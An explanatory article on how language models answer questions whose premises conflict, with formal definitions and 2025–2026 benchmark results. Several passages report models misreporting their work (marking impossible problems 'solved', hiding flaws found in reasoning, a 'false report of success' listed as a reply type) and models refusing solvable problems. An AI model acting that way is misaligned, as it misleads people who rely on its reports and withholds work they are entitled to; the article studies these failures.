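# How language models answer questions with conflicting premises, and how they can be made to give several valid answers at once

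## What is a question with conflicting premises, and what would a full answer contain?

A question has conflicting premises when its conditions cannot all be met at once, although some of them can be met together. Such a question has no correct answer as written, but it often has several defensible ones, because there is usually more than one way to make the conditions consistent and each way leads to its own answer. People ask large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, questions like this when they paste in two documents that disagree or request a schedule that cannot fit into the week.

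*FLOWEDIT* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for training models to list alternative answers. In one of the 5,000 problems in its dataset, Sarah is buying a backpack and a $12 water bottle. One tag on the backpack shows $40 and another shows $50. The clerk mentions a discount on backpacks, but Sarah has heard both 20% and 30%. After the discount she pays 8% sales tax on the whole purchase, and then she uses a $5 store credit. How much does she pay?

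| Price | Discount | Backpack after discount | With the bottle | With 8% tax | After the credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | 20% | $32 | $44 | $47.52 | **$42.52** |
| $40 | 30% | $28 | $40 | $43.20 | **$38.20** |
| $50 | 20% | $40 | $52 | $56.16 | **$51.16** |
| $50 | 30% | $35 | $47 | $50.76 | **$45.76** |

Each row starts from a *hypothesis*, a consistent choice of which conditions to trust. A *branch* is the part of a reply that states one hypothesis and works out its total. A full reply would name the two disagreements and then give four branches, each with its price, discount and total. A reply of only "$42.52" is a *silent commitment*. Its arithmetic is right under one hypothesis, but it gives the reader no sign that there are others. Replying that the total is impossible to determine is an *abstention*. This is true, but it leaves out information Sarah could use, such as the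 fact that $52 in cash is enough under any of the four hypotheses.

### Consistent subsets and the valid answer set

Tang and colleagues define the idea formally. A subset of a question's conditions is *consistent* if some assignment of values to the unknowns makes every condition in the subset true. They call a question *ill-posed* if its full set of conditions is inconsistent but smaller subsets are consistent. A consistent subset is *maximal* if adding any one of the remaining conditions would make it inconsistent.

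The backpack question has seven conditions: two prices, two discounts, the bottle, the tax and the credit. The subset {$40, bottle, tax, credit} is consistent but not maximal, because either discount could be added without a contradiction. Adding the 20% discount makes it maximal, because the two remaining conditions, the $50 price and the 30% discount, each contradict a condition already in the subset. Four subsets are maximal, and each contains five of the seven conditions.

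The *valid answer set* then collects one result from each maximal consistent subset that determines a unique answer:

Y* = { g(z) : z is a maximal consistent subset with a unique answer }

Here g(z) is the answer that follows from the conditions in z alone. Tang and colleagues write K* for the number of such subsets, so K* is 4 for the backpack question and 1 for an ordinary well-posed question.

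The word "maximal" reflects a judgment that every condition should be kept unless something contradicts it. This excludes the possibility that both tags are wrong and the backpack costs $45, although logic permits it. The definition also depends on the unstated assumption that the backpack has only one price. Without it, the tags don't conflict, since a shop can put two tags with different numbers on the same backpack.

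The conflict in the backpack question is explicit, but in other questions it is *hidden* and shows only after some reasoning. For example, any two of the conditions x = 3, y = 4 and x + y = 8 are compatible, but adding 3 and 4 shows that all three are not. There are three maximal consistent subsets, one for each condition a solver might drop. If the solver has to find the product xy, the answer is 12 without x + y = 8, 16 without x = 3 (because x must then be 4), and 15 without y = 4 (because y must then be 5).

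If the question asks for x instead, the same three hypotheses give 3, 4 and 3, so there are three branches but only two different answers. Tang and colleagues avoided this by discarding any problem in which two branches end in the same value. That makes grading simpler but leaves out a kind of question that is fairly common outside datasets.

Another problem in the dataset fits the definition less neatly. A warehouse foundation is 20 meters long and 0.6 meters deep, and concrete costs $300 per cubic meter. The architectural plans set the width at 60% of the length, which is 12 meters, but the building code requires at least 15. The concrete costs 20 × 12 × 0.6 × 300 = $43,200 under the plans. The dataset's answer under the code is $54,000, the cost at exactly 15 meters. But the code by itself allows any width from 15 meters up, so strictly speaking that subset of premises fixes only a minimum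 cost, and the formal definition would exclude it. Most people would still accept $54,000, because a builder has no reason to pour more concrete than necessary. Whether an answer is valid therefore depends partly on background assumptions like this one.

The number of hypotheses can grow exponentially with the number of conflicts. If a question contains n independent two-way conflicts, it has 2ⁿ hypotheses, because a maximal consistent subset must include exactly one side of each conflict. Including both sides would make the subset inconsistent, and if it included neither, one could still be added. The backpack question has two conflicts and therefore four possible totals, while a question with ten conflicts would have 1,024 hypotheses.

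Database researchers have long dealt with this problem. Dixit and Kolaitis (2021), in *Consistent Answers of Aggregation Queries using SAT Solvers*, study databases whose records break the database's own rules. A *repair*, in the form they study, is a maximal consistent subset of those records, and one database may have exponentially many repairs. In their running example, a bank has two records with different cities for one customer, and two records with different balances, 1,200 and −100, for one of that customer's accounts. These two conflicts produce four repairs, but the customer's total balance takes only two values, 2,200 and 900, because the city does not affect the sum.

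Dixit and Kolaitis distinguish *possible* answers, which come from at least one repair, from *consistent* answers, which come from every repair. Numerical questions often have no consistent answer, and the usual substitute is a range from the lowest possible answer to the highest. Sarah's range would be $38.20 to $51.16. This is compact and may be all she needs, but it includes amounts such as $40.00 that no hypothesis produces, and it doesn't show which tag or discount to check.

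### Why classical logic does not settle the reply

Classical logic, the standard system in modern mathematics, does not determine the right response to contradictory premises, because it allows any statement to be derived from them. Logicians call this the *principle of explosion*. Suppose that the backpack costs $40 and also that it does not cost $40, since it costs $50. The first claim implies that either the backpack costs $40 or Sarah pays nothing, because an "or" statement is true whenever one side of it is. The second claim rules out the first side, so Sarah pays nothing. The same steps would prove any other statement, such as that she pays a million dollars.

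According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996, substantially revised April 2026), William of Soissons discovered this argument in the twelfth century, but explosive logic became standard only towards the end of the nineteenth. The entry also describes how computers often store inconsistent information, through data entry mistakes or because it comes from several sources, and how hidden contradictions can then produce spurious answers to queries.

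An answer key for questions of this kind therefore rests on a convention. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026) use a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, that includes conflicting premises. Some prompts state that X₀ implies X₁, X₁ implies X₂, and so on up to X₅, then add that X₀ is true and X₂ is false, and ask whether X₅ is true. The conflict is hidden, since a solver has to take two steps from X₀ to find that X₂ is also true. The benchmark counts "Indeterminate" as correct, and Islam and colleagues explain that this is their own scoring rule, not a verdict of classical logic.

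Maximal consistent subsets offer a better reason for the label "Indeterminate". The fact X₀, the first two rules, and the denial of X₂ together produce the contradiction. Removing the denial lets X₅ follow, while removing any of the other three leaves X₅ undecided. "True" therefore follows in one of the four cases and "False" in none, so "Indeterminate" is a reasonable summary if no premise is more credible than the others.

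This way of reasoning goes back to Rescher and Manor's *On inference from inconsistent premisses* (1970). They called a statement a *weak* consequence of inconsistent premises if it follows from at least one maximal consistent subset, and an *inevitable* consequence if it follows from all of them. Each of Sarah's four totals is a weak consequence, while it is an inevitable consequence that she pays between $38.20 and $51.16. Rescher and Manor thought neither notion adequately expressed the content of the premises, because weak consequences can contradict one another and inevitable ones leave too much out. As a middle way, they used a stated criterion to choose preferred subsets and accepted whatever follows from all of those.

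We can apply such a preference to the backpack question. Twenty percent off $50 is exactly $40, so the two tags may show the price before and after the discount. On that reading, the 30% figure is the only mistake, and Sarah pays $51.16. This is a decent reason to list $51.16 first, but the reading is still a guess about the shop, and a reply that gives only this total should state the guess. Without such a criterion, all the maximal consistent subsets remain admissible, and the valid answer set contains all four totals.

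### Other questions without a single answer

Researchers use "ill-posed" in different senses. *TIPS* (2026), a study of how language models internally represent ill-posed questions, applies the word to ambiguous wording, unfamiliar facts and missing details as well as to contradictions. The definition of the valid answer set above relies on the narrower sense, in which the premises conflict. The other kinds of question call for different replies.

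If both price tags are removed from the backpack question and only the 20% discount is kept, the premises no longer conflict, but the question has *missing information*. Dropping premises will not produce a number, but a formula can still give the answer in terms of the price. If the price is p dollars, Sarah pays 1.08 × (0.8p + 12) − 5, or 0.864p + 7.96. In *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat such a conditional formula as a good response to a missing premise. They rank it above a plain refusal and below a request for the missing fact.

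It is easy to mistake a missing fact for a conflict. In another problem from Tang and colleagues, Sarah says she might invest $200, $250 or $300 at 8% simple interest for two years. The dataset treats this as a three-way conflict, with branches that end in $232, $290 and $348 (a $20 bonus and a $20 fee cancel out). But the three amounts are options, and Sarah can consider all of them without contradiction. Listing all three totals is still a sensible reply, because the problem doesn't say which amount she chose.

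*Ambiguity* lies in the wording. The answer to "What is the capital of Georgia?" is Tbilisi if the question is about the country and Atlanta if it is about the US state. In *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) call a question ambiguous when two of its valid answers cannot both be true under a single interpretation. "Where is the Colosseum?" is therefore unambiguous, because "Rome" and "Italy" are both correct. The test is based on conflict among the answers, whereas the backpack question is clearly worded but has conflicting premises. The test is still useful for such questions, since two differently worded totals count as separate valid answers only if they cannot both be true.

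A question may also contain *a single false premise*. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a query about a company's "Mars division" when the company has no such division. Its example of a contradiction is a text that puts the company's revenue at both $10 million and $12 million. In the first case, the available documents show which claim is wrong, and a good reply corrects it. In the second, the text gives no reason to prefer either figure. RefusalBench still counts a refusal as correct in both cases, with a different label for each. *AbstentionBench* (2025), which sorts questions into six scenarios in which a model should decline to answer, has a category for false premises but none for premises that contradict each other.

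A request that breaks a formal rule, such as one to divide a number by zero, has no admissible answer. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) classes such requests as *structural impossibility*.

Finally, *data may fit several explanations*. In *HypoSpace*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) show models the top view of a grid with stacks of blocks on some squares, and ask for arrangements that match that view. With three occupied squares and a height limit of three, each stack can be one, two or three blocks high, so 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 arrangements match. Here a hypothesis is an explanation that fits all the data, so the model doesn't have to discard any observations.

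In both situations the target is a set of answers, and the same measures apply. Chen and colleagues list every valid hypothesis by computer, which lets them measure validity and coverage separately. *Validity* is the share of a model's answers that are valid. *Coverage*, which they call recovery, is the share of all the valid answers that the model gives. If a reply to the backpack question listed $42.52, $38.20 and $47.00, two of its three totals would be valid, and it would cover two of the four valid answers. A reply that gave only $42.52 without mentioning the conflict would have perfect validity and a coverage of one quarter.

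### How a language model writes a reply

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in text as *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. Software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Each repetition adds one token, and the whole response is *one pass*. The order of writing matters when premises conflict, because once the text contains "the backpack costs $40", every later token depends on those words. To cover the $50 price as well, the model has to finish the answer for $40 and then start another for $50 later in the same text.

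The choice of token can involve chance. Under *greedy decoding*, which Islam and colleagues used, the software always takes the most probable token. Under *sampling*, it draws a token at random according to the probabilities. The temperature setting controls how strongly the draw favors the most probable tokens, and nucleus sampling limits the draw to the most probable tokens, up to some total probability. Tang and colleagues set the temperature to 0.7 and that total to 90%. Because sampling gives different results on different runs, one can collect several answers from a model either by asking for all of them in one pass or by sampling many separate responses and pooling them, as Chen and colleagues did.

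A model first learns by predicting the next token across a very large amount of text. *Fine-tuning* continues that training on a smaller, chosen set of examples and adjusts the weights to make similar responses more probable. An instruction-tuned model has been fine-tuned on requests paired with good replies. A worked solution with four branches can also serve as a training example.

In *reinforcement learning*, a model writes its own attempts, each attempt receives a reward, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. In mathematics, a program can assign the reward by checking whether the final answer matches a stored one. Tong and colleagues point out that a model rewarded mainly for definite answers may keep giving confident answers when the question no longer determines one. The backpack question shows how this could happen. If the stored answer is $42.52, a program that compares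 single values would give no reward for the other three totals, however good the reasoning behind them.

*Reasoning models* are language models whose further training, often of this kind, leads them to write out long reasoning before the final answer. This gives them more opportunity to detect that 3 and 4 do not add up to 8, although the final answer may not mention it.

To predict the next token, a language model converts each token of the text into a long list of numbers at each layer. These numbers are the model's *internal activations*, and researchers often call the list for one token at one layer a hidden state. They can record the activations and train a *probe*, a simple classifier, to predict a property of the question from them alone, such as whether its premises conflict. If the probe succeeds on questions outside its training set, the activations contain information about the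 conflict. A probe alone doesn't show whether the model uses that information when it writes its reply.

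## What do models do when the facts in a question contradict each other?

In tests published in 2025, language models usually answered a contradictory question as if nothing were wrong with it, unless prompted to look for errors. Several of the strongest models from the second half of 2026 reject almost every such question, while others describe the contradiction and still report the problem as solved. In these tests, a model gets credit for detecting or reporting a fault, and none of the tests requires it to work out an answer for each hypothesis.

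### The kinds of reply

For *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) inserted errors into sound mathematics problems and collected replies from 15 models. In one problem, a payphone charges $0.25 a minute, and the price drops to $0.20 after 16 minutes, but a later sentence gives the charge as $0.30 a minute. In an example of *silent commitment*, DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, priced a 36-minute call at $8.00 and never mentioned the $0.30. If the starting price were $0.30, with the same drop after 16 minutes, the call would cost $8.80.

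The same model did better on a question about a school with 60 girls and one teacher for every five students. The question gives the number of boys as twice the number of girls in one sentence and three times the number in the next. DeepSeek-V3 pointed out the conflict, chose the second ratio as "more specific", and answered that the school has 48 teachers. Li and colleagues count this as a success because the reply identifies the flaw. But the second ratio is no more specific than the first, and the reply omits the answer the first would give, 36 teachers.

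Other replies contain *long circular reasoning*. In a knitting problem, Mariah uses a quarter of a skein of yarn and her grandmother uses half a skein. A skein holds 364 yards, so Mariah's share should be 91 yards, but the problem also says that she used 182. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, went over these figures for many paragraphs, recognized the contradiction and speculated about a misprint. Its final answer was a total of 364 yards, with no mention of the quarter skein. Dropping the 182 yards instead would give 273, and dropping the length of a skein would give 546, so the answer is still a silent commitment to one of three valid answers.

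*Abstention* does not always mean that the model found the fault in the question. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, tested 14 models on 30 mechanics problems with an impossible detail and on 30 solvable counterparts. One of the models, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, declined 10 of the impossible problems and 14 of the solvable ones. Its only stated reason was the difficulty of calculating by hand, so its refusals should not be counted as detections.

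Finally, a model can *solve only the answerable part* of a question. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, asked for four properties of a steel beam under a load that would make it collapse. Three of the properties do not depend on that load. The fourth is the bending moment that remains after the load is removed, which has no valid value for a collapsed beam. A reply can therefore give three correct numbers and withhold the fourth, which is useful to an engineer if the reply also explains why that number is missing.

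### Scores on contradictions alone

Li and colleagues built 1,200 flawed problems, 300 for each of four kinds of error. One kind adds a premise that openly contradicts another, as in the payphone problem. A second adds a false conclusion, such as Mariah's 182 yards, that contradicts several premises taken together, so the conflict is hidden. The other two put a mistake into a worked solution given with a sound problem, and none of the four involves missing information.

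Across all four kinds, OpenAI's GPT-4o named the flaw in 11.0% of the problems and DeepSeek-R1 in 19.6%. DeepSeek-V3 had the highest rate of the 15 models, 40.5%. When Li and colleagues added an instruction to check the premises for errors before answering and to report any, the rate rose to 57.4% for GPT-4o, 67.7% for DeepSeek-R1 and 68.8% for DeepSeek-V3. The largest change was in o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, which went from 4.0% to 74.2%. So in many of the unprompted failures, the model was able to find the flaw but didn't report it. Li and colleagues didn't test the instruction on sound problems, so we don't know how often it would lead models to report flaws that aren't there.

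Open contradictions were the easiest for models to catch. DeepSeek-V3 pointed out more than 55% of them unprompted, and rates were lower for hidden ones. Models also caught fewer flaws in harder mathematics. Across all four kinds of error combined, DeepSeek-V3's rate fell from about 48% on grade-school problems to 29% on olympiad-level problems, the most difficult set.

The benchmark that Islam and colleagues published in November 2026 tests how models handle a single hidden contradiction. Its prompts contain a five-step chain from X₀ to X₅ in which one premise denies X₂. Islam and colleagues tested sixteen open-weight models, seven instruction-tuned and nine reasoning models. All seven instruction-tuned models followed a sound chain of 128 steps without error, but on the contradictory chain they usually answered "True". Six never gave the expected answer, "Indeterminate", and the seventh,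 Mistral Small 3.2, gave it once in 320 trials.

The reasoning models did better, but none came close to 95%, the threshold Islam and colleagues set for reliability. The table shows the share of "Indeterminate" answers for prompts with one irrelevant rule added. Each model had 20 trials per position, so one trial accounts for five percentage points.

| Model | Contradiction before the chain | Contradiction after the chain | Both |
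|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 20B | 75% | 70% | 72.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Llama 8B | 55% | 90% | 72.5% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 50% | 85% | 67.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen 7B | 50% | 75% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 25% | 60% | 42.5% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 10% | 5% | 7.5% |
| All seven instruction-tuned models | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Two more reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 14B and Phi-4-reasoning-plus, scored 52.5% and 47.5% overall. Both did better when the contradiction came first, the opposite of the pattern in four of the rows above. A second copy of Phi-4-reasoning-plus, run on a computer with less memory, completed only seven usable trials and got five right. Position matters for some models, but its effect differs between them.

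Islam and colleagues caution that these scores may partly reflect how models interpreted the three labels, "True", "False" and "Indeterminate", because the prompt did not tell them to answer "Indeterminate" when premises conflict. A model that detected the conflict but rejected the denial of X₂ would answer "True", as would a model that missed the conflict.

The two groups also had different token limits, which weakens the comparison. Instruction-tuned models had at most 128 tokens for the whole reply, while reasoning models had 6,144 or 8,192. Some of the gap in results may come from having room to work through the chain, but the result for Gemma 4 12B shows that room alone is not enough.

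### Benchmarks that also include missing information

Three other benchmarks mix contradictory questions with questions that lack information, and their published scores do not separate the two. The benchmarks are still useful for comparing how well a model solves problems and how well it recognizes faulty ones.

Ma, Dai and colleagues created 1,129 faulty math problems by making small changes to sound ones (*Large Language Models Struggle with Unreasonability in Math Problems*, AAAI, 2026). About 29% contain inconsistent conditions. The rest leave a variable undefined, misuse units, rely on an invalid assumption or describe an absurd situation. A grading model gave a reply one point for identifying and explaining the main flaw, and half a point for a partial or vague explanation.

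The 19 models in this test date from early 2025 or before. The average score was 0.891 for xAI's Grok-3-Reasoning, 0.815 for DeepSeek-R1, 0.607 for GPT-4o and 0.538 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, solved 89.4% of the original problems but scored only 0.267 on the faulty versions. Ma and colleagues also rescored each model using only the problems whose original version it could solve reliably. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose only to 0.276, so weak mathematics does not explain its failures.

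DeepSeek-R1 scored higher than DeepSeek-V3 here, 0.815 to 0.594, but in the tests by Li and colleagues it named flaws only half as often as DeepSeek-V3. Some difference in scores is expected because the two benchmarks use different flaws and graders. But the models' order also reversed, which is a reason to distrust any general ranking based on one benchmark.

*SOOHAK* (Son, Kim and colleagues, May 2026), a research-level mathematics benchmark, includes 99 faulty problems. Mathematicians had submitted them as genuine problems, but reviewers rejected them because they contained contradictions, lacked assumptions or had no unique answer. A model gets credit only if it explains that the problem is faulty as written. A specific answer counts as wrong, and so does a refusal that doesn't address the mathematics.

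| Model | Faulty problems diagnosed | Hard sound problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 49.5% | 9.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 43.8% | 11.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.1% | 15.7% |
| GPT-5 | 43.1% | 26.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41.4% | 30.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.6% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.7% | 8.0% |

These percentages are averages over three attempts at each problem. GLM-5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did best on the faulty problems, although Gemini 3 Pro solved about three times as many of the sound ones. GLM-5 diagnosed 73.7% of the faulty problems in at least one of its three attempts, so a single reply is a poor guide to whether a model can find a particular flaw.

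The third benchmark, *ReliableMath* (Xue et al., 2025), contains 313 solvable problems and 1,102 unsolvable variants, made by removing or contradicting essential information. In *More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026), Zoumpoulidi, Xiros and Paraskevopoulos translated the problems into French and Greek and tested six open-weight models. When prompted only for a step-by-step solution, two Qwen3 models declined roughly 25% of the unsolvable problems, and the other four declined fewer.

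With a second prompt, the models first had to judge whether the problem was solvable and could answer "unsolvable." Every model abstained far more often. The models also refused some solvable problems, and the Qwen3 models and Google's Gemma 4 did so more often in French and Greek than in English. Two models that other developers had adapted to French or Greek made most of their unnecessary refusals in the language they had been adapted to. Such a prompt therefore makes a model more likely to decline questions in general, as well as better at recognizing faulty ones.

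One of the contradictory problems shows how much the label "unsolvable" matters. Aimeville has 1,000 residents, of whom 195 own a diamond ring, 367 own golf clubs and 562 own a garden spade, but "each of the 900 residents" owns a bag of candy hearts. Exactly 437 people own two of the four things, and exactly 234 own three. The task is to find how many own all four.

If everyone owns candy hearts, the answer is 73 whether the town has 900 or 1,000 residents. The rings, sets of clubs and spades total 1,124. The 437 people with exactly two things own one of these items each, and the 234 people with exactly three things own two each, for a total of 905. The remaining 219 items belong to people who own all three as well as candy hearts, so there are 73 such people. The answer becomes uncertain only if 900 of the 1,000 residents own candy hearts and the other 100 do not.

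The benchmark still treats the problem as unsolvable. Zoumpoulidi and colleagues used a grading model that labels a reply "solved" unless it ends by concluding that the problem has no solution. A reply that pointed out the two population figures and explained why both lead to 73 would probably count as a failure, although it would be more helpful than a refusal. The same applies to a reply that gave a different answer for each hypothesis.

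### Longer reasoning on faulty questions

The finding that faulty questions cause excessive reasoning comes from work on missing information. In *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) removed one number from each of 582 grade-school problems. DeepSeek-R1 wrote an average of 1,226 tokens for the complete problems and 3,246 for the incomplete ones, yet it declined to answer only 16.5% of the incomplete ones. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, wrote about 200 tokens in either case and declined to answer 46.9% of the incomplete problems.

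Fan and colleagues call this *overthinking*. In an extreme example, they asked DeepSeek-R1 "What is the value of a?" with no other information, and it produced thousands of tokens before answering 2. Reasoning models often detected early on that something was missing, but instead of stopping they returned to the question and guessed what the user had meant. OpenAI's o1 also overthought, writing 838 tokens instead of 348, but it declined 55.7% of the incomplete problems, more than any other model in the comparison.

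Some models also reason for longer when facts contradict each other, as the knitting problem shows. On the easy problems from Li and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1's average reply grew from 956 tokens to 2,590 when the problem contained an error, and OpenAI's o3-mini's grew from 328 to 1,279. GPT-4o's grew only from 195 to 219. These averages include problems with other flaws as well as contradictions.

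Ma and colleagues found many more phrases such as "rethink" and "I misunderstood" in reasoning models' replies to faulty problems. The replies also repeated more ten-token sequences and used a less varied vocabulary. In their opening example, Zaid earns $6,000, spends two-thirds of it on rent, donates three-quarters of the rest and gives $700 to his daughter, which leaves him $200 short. A reasoning model kept correcting itself for more than 14,000 tokens, when it could have said that Zaid had spent more than he earned.

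Qwen3 is the easiest model to use for judging whether the extra reasoning helps, because users can switch its reasoning mode on and off. The table shows how its largest version performed in the tests by Li and colleagues. The detection rates are for all the flawed problems, and the lengths are for the easy ones.

| Qwen3-235B | Flaw named | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 24.7% | 347 |
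| Reasoning on | 35.3% | 3,629 |
| Reasoning off, told to check the premises | 70.0% | 522 |
| Reasoning on, told to check the premises | 70.1% | 1,776 |

Without an instruction to check the premises, reasoning raised the rate at which the model pointed out contradictions by about eleven percentage points and made its responses ten times as long. The instruction itself raised the rate by 45 points and added fewer than 200 tokens. Once the model had the instruction, reasoning made almost no difference. Li and colleagues suggest that training rewards models for completing tasks as if the premises were correct, so a model may leave a contradiction out of its final answer even after finding it while reasoning.

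More effort did not help on Soohak's faulty problems either. When Son and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-120b from medium to high, the share of hard sound problems it solved at least once in three attempts rose from 18.5% to 26.5%. With five times as many tokens available, it reached 29.7%. On the faulty problems, the share fell from 60.6% to 52.5% with high effort and was 55.6% with the extra tokens. There were only 99 faulty problems, so the decline may be due to chance, but they show no sign of the improvement seen on the sound ones.

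These results suggest that reasoning helps a model find a conflict that takes several steps to detect, as in the chain from X₀ to X₅. Once the model has found the conflict, more reasoning seems to help little. The model still has to report the conflict instead of trying to reconcile the premises, and a larger token budget doesn't make it do so.

### Models from the second half of 2026

Yang and Wang's mechanics problems provide the most direct evidence on recent models. They ran the first round of tests at the end of September 2026. In one problem, a beam rests on a bed that can push it up but cannot pull it down. Under the stated loads, its left end should lift by 3.49 mm, but the problem also gives a gauge reading of 2.84 mm downward at that end. The conflict is hidden until a solver calculates the lift. Two independent methods of calculation confirmed the contradiction in every such problem.

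Four models each responded differently to this problem. OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra explained the mismatch and returned the status "cannot solve". Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 pointed out the same mismatch but ignored the gauge, solved for a lifted beam and marked the problem "solved". Claude Sonnet 5 treated the gauge reading as confirmation that the end had stayed down. Claude Haiku 4.5 based its calculation on the gauge reading without checking it.

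The prompt did not warn that problems might be faulty, although every model had to choose between "solved" and "cannot solve". GPT-6-Astra, GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 rejected all 30 impossible problems. Claude Sonnet 5.5 rejected 28, Fable 5.1 rejected 27 and Claude Opus 5 rejected 23. Older or smaller Claude models did far worse, with Opus 4.8 rejecting seven, Sonnet 5 three and Haiku 4.5 two. Skill at solving sound problems did not explain these differences. GPT-5.5 solved 16 of 25 separate sound problems and rejected 28 of the impossible ones, while Opus 4.8 solved 19 and rejected seven.

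Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 failed to reject an impossible problem in 12 cases in total. The model stated the flaw in all 12 replies, and in 11 it went on to answer a corrected version of the problem. Yang and Wang count these replies as failures because software that reads only the status would register a solved problem. In five of the 11, the correction appeared only in the prose and not in the structured part of the answer that a program would normally read. Such a reply can still be more useful to a human reader than a bare "cannot solve", since the model names the conflict and works out the answer under one hypothesis. Eight of the 12 cases involved the beam and the gauge, where ignoring the gauge is an obvious repair.

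These scores can be unstable. Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 problems in three earlier runs, but only 12 in a second round of tests from September 30 to October 1. Yang and Wang could not determine whether Anthropic had changed the model or whether its replies varied more than the first three runs suggested. In the same round, they tried an answer format that replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a reason.

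| Model | Impossible problems rejected, original format | Impossible problems rejected, "flawed" format | Sound problems solved, original format | Sound problems solved, "flawed" format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 12 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Opus 4.8 | 9 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 24 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 27 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 11 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

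With the new format, all four models rejected nearly all the impossible problems, but three of them solved fewer sound problems. Sonnet 5.5 had already rejected most of the impossible problems, and the number of pairs in which it handled both versions correctly fell from 26 to 25. The format might have prompted the models to check the problem as well as giving them a better way to report a flaw. In the first round, Opus 4.8 had not mentioned the flaw in most of the impossible problems it failed to reject, so a more convenient label alone is unlikely to explain its improvement.

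In the follow-up study, from October 2026, Yang and Wang varied how far a problem went beyond a physical limit. They gave 12 models 20 beams loaded past the point of collapse and 18 disks spinning faster than their bursting speed, along with an equal number of possible designs. Opus 5.5, GPT-6-Astra and GPT-6.1-Sol rejected all 38 impossible designs and none of the possible ones. Opus 5 rejected nine of the 18 impossible disks but only one of the 20 impossible beams, although it solved all 20 possible beams and calculated the collapse load accurately when asked for it separately. Some of the impossible beams it accepted carried loads 10% or 30% above the collapse load.

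An unstated assumption explains some of the original failures, but most of them persisted after it was stated. Two sections of different strength meet at the beam's middle support, and standard theory uses the weaker one to calculate the limit. If a solver uses the stronger one, all but six of the impossible beams become possible. When Yang and Wang stated that the weaker section sets the limit, Opus 5 still rejected only four of the 20 beams, and 13 of its 16 other replies said that the load was too high.

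Google's Gemini 4 Argon rejected all 18 impossible disks but only three of the 20 impossible beams. It accepted two others and gave no answer for the remaining 15, compared with four unanswered beams among the 20 possible ones. Ten of the 15 impossible-beam runs without an answer reached the 45-minute time limit, and the other five ended after software errors. The time-outs resemble the overthinking of earlier reasoning models, but the model may have been doing a long calculation rather than reasoning in circles.

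On October 26, Yang and Wang tested new designs in problems that stated the support rule and declared all the data exact. They asked some models for a full set of results and, in separate runs, asked only whether the load or speed was possible. Opus 5 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted some impossible designs when asked for full results. When asked only about feasibility, they rejected every impossible design and none of the possible ones, so asking these two models that question before requesting the calculation would have caught every impossible design.

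## What do models do when a task's requirements cannot all be met?

In most tests, a model given incompatible requirements meets some, breaks others and doesn't mention the conflict. The same models can often point out the conflict when asked to look for one. Some models from 2026 do explain it unprompted, but others still don't, even when they have identified it in their reasoning.

The conflicts in mathematics and logic problems concern facts, such as the price of Sarah's backpack, which a call to the shop could settle. Checking a fact like this can't settle a conflict between requirements, because the right choice depends on what the person wants most. The model also has to produce something, such as an email, a timetable or a program, and whatever it produces will break at least one requirement.

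Suppose someone asks for a camping checklist that names 60 items, each in one word, using fewer than 50 words in total. The list needs at least 60 words, 11 more than the limit allows.

| Kind of response | What the person receives |
|---|---|
| Silent commitment to the limit | A list of 49 items, with no sign that 11 are missing |
| Silent commitment to the items | A list of 60 words, with no mention of the limit |
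| False report of success | The same 60 words, introduced as "all 60 items in under 50 words" |
| Stated relaxation | The 60-word list, with a note that 60 items can't fit within the limit |
| Clarifying question | No list yet, but a question about whether to drop the limit or 11 of the items |
| Abstention | A statement that the task is impossible |
| Several branches | The conflict, the full list, and a 49-item version with a note of what it omits |

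For tasks like this, a hypothesis is a choice of which requirements to keep. If "name all 60 items" counts as one requirement, there are two hypotheses, one without the limit and one without the complete list. If each item counts separately, there are about 343 billion, the number of ways to choose 49 items from 60. A reply could not list them all, but it could explain the choice and give an example of each kind.

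### Conflicting instructions

For *ConInstruct*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 short requests for emails, plans, stories, reviews, articles and answers to open questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o added six types of constraint to each request: content, keywords, phrases, length, format and style. This brought the average length to 139 words. GPT-4o then wrote new constraints that each contradicted an existing one. Two annotators corrected the results, and a third removed any unreasonable ones. They revised vague conflicts, such as "150–200 words" against "brief", because a short email could satisfy both.

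The conflicts fall into nine types. Six are between two constraints of the same kind, such as using "bank" as a verb and using it as a noun. The other three are between a required phrase and a keyword, content or style constraint. Most of the conflicts are obvious, but a few take some arithmetic to spot. For example, an email with five paragraphs of at least 80 words each has at least 400 words, so it can't also stay within 300. Appending one new constraint at a time to the end of an instruction produced 864 instructions, each with a single conflict.

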